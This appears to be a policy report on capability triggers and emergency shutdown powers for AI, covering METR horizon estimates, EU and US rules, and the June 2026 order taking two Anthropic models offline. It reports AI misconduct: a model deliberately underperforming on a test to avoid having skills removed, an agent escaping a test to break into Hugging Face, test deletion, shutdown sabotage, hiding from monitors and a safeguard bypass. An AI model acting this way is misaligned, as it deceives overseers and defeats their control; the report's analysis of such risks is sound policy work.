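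Real estimates have been worse than that. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A trigger using the central estimate would fire almost ten months late if the true horizon was 66 hours, which is 5.5 times the central estimate, and nearly five months early if it was 5.3 hours.

Capability also rises in steps, as developers finish new models. The estimated horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If the best model is just below the level, the next one may be far above it, and even a perfect test could not show this until the model existed. The institute can warn developers and officials when a model comes within one doubling of the level, but this might give them only a few weeks' notice.

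A trigger still handles uncertainty about the pace of progress much better than a fixed date does. Suppose the level is six doublings away. Models will reach it in one year if capability doubles every two months, but will take more than three years if it doubles every six and a half months. Legislators who choose a date must guess the pace, and their possible error grows with every extra doubling. A trigger's error depends on the test, not on how far away the level is. Measured in months, that error shrinks when progress speeds up, because the doubling time *d* is shorter.

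### False alarms and missed alarms

Whoever drafts the rule must also choose how sure the institute has to be that a model has passed the trigger level. Suppose the level is 10 hours. METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and the low end of the interval was 5.3 hours. The trigger would fire if the rule required only a best estimate above the level, but not if it required near certainty. If the duties started as soon as the institute couldn't rule out that a model had passed the level, an earlier and weaker model would probably have fired the trigger. As long as the interval stays this wide, requiring near certainty would delay the duties by more than 14 months compared with that last standard, which is a bigger difference than most arguments about the level itself would make.

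In May 2025, under its own if-then commitments, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had passed the relevant capability level, but it could no longer rule this out. A company gives up fairly little by doing this, since it can relax its own safeguards later. A law that applies the same standard to the whole industry will produce more false alarms, which will most burden developers with few staff to spare.

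Testing many models also makes a false alarm more likely. If ten models are just below the level, and each has a 5% chance of an estimate above it, the chance that at least one sets off the trigger is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. Retesting every model that scores above the level on fresh tasks cuts this to about 2.5% and takes a few extra weeks. Retesting doesn't help with errors that both tests share, such as a bias in the institute's estimates of how long people need to do the tasks.

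A false alarm makes developers pay for safeguards too early, but the legislature can end the duties. If the trigger misses a dangerous model, that model may be in wide use with no duty in force. This favours a trigger that is easy to meet for inexpensive duties such as reporting, and one that is harder to meet for duties that would stop a company from using its model.

### When developers or models can influence the result

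A developer whose model would meet the trigger has reasons to keep the model's score low. It could test the model with poor tools or little computing time, use it only in-house, or give outside testers a weaker version. It also decides what the testers may publish. Anthropic redacted evidence even from METR's assessment, which had no legal consequences. A company would have far more reason to withhold evidence if the result could impose duties on it.

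The draft therefore needs to treat a model as above the level if the institute can't produce a valid result within, say, 60 days because the developer hasn't given it proper access. The developer then has to cooperate to avoid the duties. The law could also require developers to hand over their internal test results, with penalties for leaving out the best ones. Neither measure works for a model the institute doesn't know about, so developers would have to report large training runs, as they already must in the EU.

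Models may also behave differently when tested. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported an experiment that closely resembles a legal trigger. Apollo gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with documents stating that any model scoring above 50% would have its arithmetic skills removed. The model answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 99% when the documents favoured a high score. The set-up was artificial, and the documents made the consequence obvious. But a standby rule would be public, and developers train models on large amounts of public text, so later models may well have information about the trigger and its level.

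To avoid underestimating a model, testers can train it briefly on similar tasks, which often brings out skills that it didn't show at first, and compare its test results with its work for real customers. Neither method is certain to work. A score that falls from 99% to 34% could also produce an error well beyond the factor of two that the draft allows for. Such underestimates lead to missed alarms, which is another reason for a cautious standard of proof.

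### The EU's trigger for high-risk rules

The closest precedent in AI law is a trigger that the European Commission proposed and the EU's legislators removed. It concerned the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, policing and border control, and AI used as a safety component in products. The duties were to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for products. By late 2025, the technical standards that show companies how to comply were behind schedule, and setting up the national authorities to enforce the rules had also been delayed.

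The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, would tie the start of the duties to a Commission decision that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, such as standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. Companies would then have six months to comply for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 12 months for products. If no decision came in time, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. To bring the start forward, the Commission would therefore have to decide before June 2027 for the listed uses, or before August 2027 for products.

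The proposal had most of the parts of a standby rule, but its trigger level was vague because it didn't define "adequate" support. It also set no date by which the Commission had to decide. The Commission would have judged whether support was adequate even though it wrote some of that support itself. A company could follow the work on standards, but it couldn't know when the Commission would be satisfied.

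Interest groups disagreed about the trigger, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted to keep the link to standards because its members need standards and guidance before they can comply. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, agreed. Two telecoms associations wanted the duties to start a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for fixed dates instead and proposed the Commission's own latest dates. The EU's data protection authorities questioned whether a moveable deadline undermines legal certainty, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

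On 13 March 2026, the Council replaced the trigger with those two dates. The Council of the EU's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence* gives no specific reason for this change, although the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna, speaking for the presidency, said the proposal as a whole would bring "greater legal certainty".

Parliament was more explicit. In the explanatory statement to the committee report, the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the two lead members gave "legal certainty and predictability" as the reason for replacing the Commission's decision with a set timeline. One of them, Arba Kokalari, said in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* that companies "now need clarity on whether they are high risk or not". The committees approved the report by 101 votes to 9. According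 to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the full Parliament then backed fixed dates by 569 votes to 45, for the same stated reason.

The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), uses the fixed dates. Its preamble adds that the Commission should have the support ready "in due time". Companies now know when the duties will start, but the EU gave up the chance to start them earlier. Even if the standards are ready in early 2027, the duties for hiring systems won't apply until December. If the standards are late again, either companies will have to comply without them or the legislators will have to postpone the duties a second time.

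This precedent is limited because the trigger measured whether paperwork was ready rather than how capable AI was, and the Commission used it to delay duties that were already law. A published task horizon would be easier for companies to follow than the Commission's opinion of what is adequate. But the objection about certainty would still apply, because no company can know when a rival's model will set off the trigger. Lead times of six and 12 months didn't persuade the legislators, so the draft's six months probably wouldn't either.

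The episode also shows that lawmakers can delay any rule passed in advance before it takes effect. The high-risk duties had been law for almost two years, with fixed start dates, when the EU postponed them weeks before most were due to apply. Opponents of a standby rule could seek a similar delay as models approach the trigger level. Skladany counts the freedom to amend such rules as an advantage, but that freedom also makes the promise of a stable future law less believable.

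### Extended unemployment benefits in the United States

Since 1970, the United States has used a trigger to extend unemployment benefits. Most states pay regular benefits for up to 26 weeks. When unemployment in a state is high enough, a federal-state programme called Extended Benefits adds up to 13 weeks, or up to 20 in some states.

The standard trigger uses the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. The average over 13 weeks must be at least 5%, and at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. States can add a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, whose three-month average must be at least 6.5%, and at least 110% of its level in the same months of either of the previous two years. The extra benefits start about three weeks after a state meets the condition. Once they start or stop, they stay that way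 for at least 13 weeks, which prevents constant switching when the rate hovers around the threshold.

The programme has often been too slow or too hard to activate. The standard indicator leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits, so it can fall while long-term unemployment rises. In 1981 Congress raised the level needed to activate the programme from 4% to 5% and abolished a separate national trigger. Congress has since passed a temporary programme of extra benefits in every recession (in 1982, 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020). In 2008 this took until 30 June, about seven months after the recession began.

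In 2020 Congress approved extra weeks of unemployment benefits on 27 March, six weeks before data published on 8 May showed that unemployment had reached 14.7% in April. Averaging delayed the signal further. Because the rate had been 3.5% in February and 4.4% in March, the national three-month average was still only about 7.5%. The trigger was useful as a second line of support, since Extended Benefits started in most states later that year without a new vote.

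The comparison with earlier years caused a different failure after the 2008 recession. Unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer rising, so states began to fail the test. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let states compare the rate with three earlier years instead of two. States still lost the extra benefits during 2012, when national unemployment was around 8%.

This is a reason to avoid AI triggers that depend on a rate of change. If the draft rule required the horizon to have doubled within the past six months, a pause in progress would end the duties while the dangerous models remained in use. Averaging also has a bigger drawback for AI. It removes noise, but the average horizon over the past year lags far behind the newest model's. Minimum on and off periods matter less, because the best models' capability doesn't go up and down as unemployment does.

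Unemployment is also much easier to measure. Government statisticians have tracked it with a monthly survey for decades, and the people who answer gain nothing by shifting the national rate. Congress could also see how the trigger had performed in one recession and adjust it before the next.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading when share prices fall by a preset amount in a day. American exchanges introduced market-wide breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day in October 1987. The first level was a fall of 250 points, about 12% of the index at the time.

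A trigger set as a fixed number of points became outdated as the market rose, much as a fixed compute threshold does. The exchanges raised the first trigger to a fall of 350 points, but by October 1997 that was only about 4.5% of the index. On 27 October the Dow fell 350 points and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the fall soon reached the second trigger of 550 points, about 7%, and the exchanges closed early. The next year they switched to percentages, with the first trigger at 10%.

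That level was too high for the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 to trigger the breaker, though the Dow fell about 9% during the day, most of it within minutes. Since 2013 the levels have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, a broader index. The first two halt trading for 15 minutes, and the third ends trading for the day. Falls of 7% halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and the index did not reach the 13% level on any of those days.

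China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The index reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, saying it had done more harm than good. It attributed this to a "magnet effect", in which investors hurried to sell as prices approached a level, fearing they would lose the chance, and so pushed prices towards it faster. With only two percentage points between the halt and the closure, many sold as soon as trading resumed.

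Developers might react to an AI trigger in a similar way if the rule exempts existing models. The final text of the EU's high-risk rules already creates this incentive. A company that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the start date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. If the draft rule had such an exemption, a developer close to 250 hours would gain by releasing its model early, perhaps with less testing. The duties should therefore cover models already in use when the trigger is met.

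A circuit breaker is easier to get right than an AI trigger. Everyone can see share prices within seconds, an exchange can halt trading at once, and a false alarm usually stops trading for only 15 minutes. Measuring an AI model takes weeks, and the duties that follow may take months to carry out. American exchanges also had decades of market falls to help them correct their trigger levels, but the best AI models pass any given level of capability only once. The institute could partly make up for this by testing a draft trigger on past models before the law passes, to see when it would have fired and how often it would have been wrong.

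## Giving governments emergency powers over AI models

Delegated powers and standby rules both need months to take effect. Even the draft standby rule for AI agents allows eight months for testing and preparation before its main duties apply. Emergency powers are meant for events that would leave a government only days or hours to act, such as an AI agent spreading through hospital networks.

### Why supporters want the power written in advance

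In an emergency, how fast the incident grows matters more than how fast AI capability grows. Suppose an agent is breaking into computers, and the number it controls doubles every six hours. By the same formula, 2^(L/d), a response that takes 12 hours lets the number grow fourfold, and one that takes 48 hours lets it grow 256-fold. No legislature can draft and debate a bill in that time.

Supporters also argue that governments will act in a crisis even if no law fits, by stretching one that legislators wrote for another purpose. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, says the US Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Legislators are more likely to set sensible limits if they write the power before a crisis, when they can calmly decide who may give an order, what that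 person must establish first and how a company can appeal.

An order also achieves nothing if the company can't carry it out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that backs the American bill, points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. Developers can already cut off access to models that run on their own servers, so a legal duty would add most where the goal is to block one dangerous use without cutting off everyone else. That takes engineering that a company has to do in advance.

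### Who the American bill covers

The main American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. Congress, 2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks.

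The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Assuming a chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. If cloud prices halved, the amount of computation needed to reach the bill's threshold would automatically double.

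The bill covers a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the technology to third parties. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The revenue test may be a serious weakness. A model released in March 2026 had no revenue in 2025, so on a strict reading it couldn't bring its developer under the Act until January 2027. By then the developer would probably have replaced it. A regulator could avoid this by treating a family of models as one technology, but it's unclear whether the bill allows that.

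CISA could also fix it by rule, because the agency would have to update the definitions of the companies and systems covered within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would weigh the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities, how developers release them, and the need to cover work that could advance AI for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This delegated power has a yearly deadline, unlike the EU's power to change its threshold. It doesn't let CISA change the definition of an incident, which has its own problems.

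### What developers must be able to do

CISA would also have 90 days to write rules on shutdown. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down altogether. They would also have to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that they or the Secretary had identified as a risk.

When writing these rules, CISA must consider graduated measures for cases with evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the system down, limit its users or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It might also move services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. CISA must also consider the danger that any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

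The duty is hard to apply to models with openly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a developer can switch off its own servers but not the copies on other people's machines. A duty that covers every copy amounts to a ban on releasing such models openly, while one that covers only the copies the developer runs leaves the rest working. The bill directs CISA, when updating the definitions, to consider how developers release weights, which leaves this choice largely to the agency.

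### The four kinds of incident

The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds, and none counts if it happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
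- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires harm, so the government wouldn't always have to wait for a disaster. The fourth is so broad that it could cover everyday faults. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program arguably pursues a goal that nobody intended. If such faults counted, companies would file reports constantly and the Secretary would nearly always have grounds for some order. The main limit would be the requirement that an order be proportionate.

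The list is much narrower for misuse. If criminals discover how to make an obedient model design a weapon, the Secretary would probably have to wait for deaths or large losses, because the model hasn't hidden anything or resisted anyone. The power to give orders depends on an incident that has already happened. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the bill as letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The graduated measures do refer to credible risk, but they concern what companies must be able to do.

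### Orders, appeals and penalties

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it has complied. CISA checks compliance through audits, inspections or other technical evidence, and the Secretary reports to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for that report and no expiry date for orders.

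A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, whose department issued the order, to reconsider it, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and no reply counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review it, but the court has no deadline for deciding.

Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so even the lower penalty could exceed that revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day, so the maximum penalty for defying an emergency order would be about 15% of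 its revenue. But the Attorney General could also ask a court to compel the company to comply.

### Would the July 2026 incident have qualified?

In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The sponsors cite this incident as a reason for the bill, which they introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Lieu's office presents the bill as a remedy, but the Secretary probably could not have used the emergency power in this case.

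The exclusion for testing is the clearest obstacle. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI described the event as part of an evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agent had left that environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so OpenAI could argue that everything the agent did was part of the test.

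Whether the bill covers the agent would also be disputed. Roll Call reports that the agent combined a released model with one that OpenAI hadn't yet released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) indicates that the bill applies to technology that a company makes available to third parties and includes a revenue test. The government might rely on the released model, if that model passed the revenue test. It would then have to show that the agent pursued an unintended goal, although the agent had been told to hack and only the target was wrong.

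Excluding tests is partly justified, because companies would have a reason to test less if a bad laboratory result could lead to a shutdown order. A better rule would exclude only what stays inside the test environment and count anything that reaches an outside system. It would also cover models that companies use only in-house, since a developer's newest model usually stays in-house for a while.

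The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse and must be reintroduced. If it passes in December, CISA's first rules will be due around March.

### British proposals for last-resort powers

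Britain has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can use it to make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy, money or communications. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. An AI incident could meet this test, but the Act doesn't require anyone to build a way to shut a model down. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has urged the government to take specific powers to prepare for and respond to AI security incidents.

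Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add emergency powers over AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules on protecting essential networks. His amendment, *Last-resort powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have let ministers make regulations allowing them to order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems running in them. Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs sponsored it. The campaign group ControlAI says it worked on the proposal with Sobel (*UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*).

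A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that someone or something had compromised an important network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. This test would have been easier to satisfy than the American one, because reasonable belief was enough and it didn't matter whether the AI acted by itself or a person directed it. But some compromise had to exist already, and the AI system had to be available to many people in Britain or to essential services. The power would again not have covered an agent that a developer used only in-house.

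Sobel's amendment would also have made data-centre operators install the equipment for a shutdown, keep a secure line to ministers and hold regular exercises. Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days. If they used related powers to enforce the operators' duties, such as closing premises, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation. None of this would have been ready when the bill passed, because ministers would first have had to write the regulations.

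The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June 2026, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it. There, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model stayed available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

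The government has pursued narrower powers instead. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a government proposal to let ministers direct essential services to stop using a supplier's products if those products pose a risk to national security. The power would cover any goods or services, which could include an AI model, even if the supplier is abroad. A minister could tell a British power company to disconnect a model in California, but couldn't use the power to shut the model down. Ministers would first have to consult the company and the supplier where practicable, unless doing so would harm national security.

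On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government proposed a further amendment on AI and cyber security, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that the clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and that Parliament would have hardly any time to examine it. The bill's last main stage for amendments was due on 26 October.

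A separate AI law looks further off. At the end of November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and indicated that such principles should come before a dedicated British bill. This fits the government's argument that national shutdown powers can't reach models abroad, but reaching an agreement between many countries is likely to take longer than passing a British law.

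### The EU's power to restrict or recall a model

Unlike the American and British proposals, the EU's powers are already law. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also require measures to reduce that risk. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

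The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", without having to show that an incident has occurred. It could therefore act on evidence that a model would help people build weapons before anyone had done so. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and end the matter. In an urgent case, the Commission could skip the dialogue and go straight to a restriction.

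The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond, so a fine takes longer to impose than the restriction itself.

Article 93 is a product-safety power that the Commission could use in an emergency. It doesn't require developers to keep a tested shutdown mechanism, and it sets no timetable measured in hours. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover an escape by an unreleased model, which is much the same gap as in the American bill.

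| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel amendment | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must establish | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a compromise posing a catastrophic risk | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Who must act | Large AI companies | Mainly data-centre operators | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
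| Strongest measure | Shutdown of the system | Shutdown of a data centre | Recall of the model |
| Latest position | In a House committee in late November 2026 | Rejected by the government in September 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026 |

### Practical objections and replies

A government can use an emergency power only once it knows there is an emergency. Under the American bill, a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. In the example of the spreading agent, 15 days is long enough for 60 doublings, so the incident would be over long before the deadline. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a faster first report, within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Victims may also report an incident themselves, as Hugging Face did in July.

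A shorter deadline would help, but companies may hesitate to report something that could get their main product shut down. The American bill reduces this problem a little by exempting reported information from freedom-of-information requests and directing the Secretary to consider voluntary disclosure when setting penalties. Even after a prompt report, officials have to work out what the system did, and they need people who can interpret the evidence within hours.

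The British government's objection about copies abroad is strong for Britain, which hosts few of the leading models, but weaker for the United States, where the companies that run many of them are based. An American order could stop such a model worldwide unless someone had stolen its weights. No country can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so governments can intervene effectively on open models only before release. A British order could still protect particular services, so the proposed power over suppliers is more useful to Britain than a power to switch off data centres.

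A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. The harm would be most serious during a cyberattack, when defenders may be using the same model to find and repair weaknesses. Turning off a whole data centre is worse, because it may also host unrelated services. The American bill's options to slow a system, disable one capability or return to an earlier version would avoid much of this harm. Returning to an earlier version works only if customers have kept it usable, and many will not pay for that unless a regulator requires it.

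An attacker who forged a government order or took over a company's shutdown controls might also cause the disruption that the power exists to prevent. In the Commons debate on the British bill, MPs raised a similar worry about hostile kill switches in imported equipment. One described how Norway and Denmark had discovered that a foreign supplier might be able to disable hundreds of their buses, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

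The American bill lowers this risk by leaving the controls with each company, so the government sends an order instead of operating them itself. The company can then check that the order is genuine, though this causes some delay. DW notes that the system therefore depends on private companies' cooperation, and raises the concern that future models may be able to bypass a kill switch. Engineers can make that harder by keeping the last cut-off outside the model's reach, for example by letting staff disconnect the servers by hand, but this doesn't help once a model has copied itself to computers the company doesn't control.

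## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

The United States provides the clearest example so far of a government using a legal power to act quickly on a frontier model, although it had no law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable 5 came back online on 1 July.

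Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both released on 9 June, use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 is for the general public and has automated filters that block requests for help with hacking.

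### From a warning to a shutdown in about a day

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

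Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites another source who said the government had not raised such a threat before. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

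The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If the 1 p.m. call went as the source described, the 90 minutes had run out almost three hours earlier, so they were a deadline for withdrawing the models voluntarily. Several later accounts instead treat them as the time Anthropic had to obey the order. The order took effect immediately, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

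The government took about a day to get from Amazon's warning to a shutdown, and Anthropic complied within five hours of the letter. This speed was possible partly because Anthropic could cut off access without new engineering, whereas improving the safeguards took more than two weeks.

Officials also knew the model already. The government had helped test Fable 5 before its release, and Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the launch. By then some officials distrusted the company. They had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing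 for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A government would probably need longer to act if it first heard of a danger from an outsider and had never examined the model.

### How an export licence became an off switch

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive technology, issued the order through an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter privately notifies a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that a letter applies immediately, so BIS avoids the delay of publishing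 a draft rule for comment.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
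- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations** lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Under this section the Bureau of Industry and Security can either notify a company individually or publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It chose the private route.

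The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The restriction therefore covered users in allied countries, foreign users in America and many of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order gave it no time to build one. It could only be sure of complying by turning both models off for everyone.

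A legal restriction can thus have much wider effects than its wording suggests if the company hasn't prepared a way to cut off only some users. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, so it might be able to obey a similar order more narrowly. But a narrower result may not have satisfied the officials. Before sending the letter, they had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, which the export order achieved.

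The shutdown interrupted work outside the United States. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as evidence that their countries depend too heavily on American AI. Mythos 5's partners also lost a tool for finding and fixing weaknesses in their systems, even though the problem Amazon had reported was with Fable 5's safeguards.

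### Was the danger serious enough?

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Sacks said the weakness in Fable 5 made it possible to operate a cyber weapon. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

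In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such evaluations were the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. It found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

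Anthropic had an interest in this result, but its comparison is specific enough that others who have Amazon's report could repeat it. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick signed the order. On the public evidence, the bypass didn't justify a worldwide shutdown.

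The government's better argument is that the bypass mattered mainly as a warning. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, so a serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards would have given attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Officials couldn't know within a day whether a worse bypass would follow, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a broad one. But this argument applies almost as well to Fable 5 after its return. The improved filter blocks the technique Amazon reported more than 99% of the time, but other techniques may still work. The filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, which go to an older model instead.

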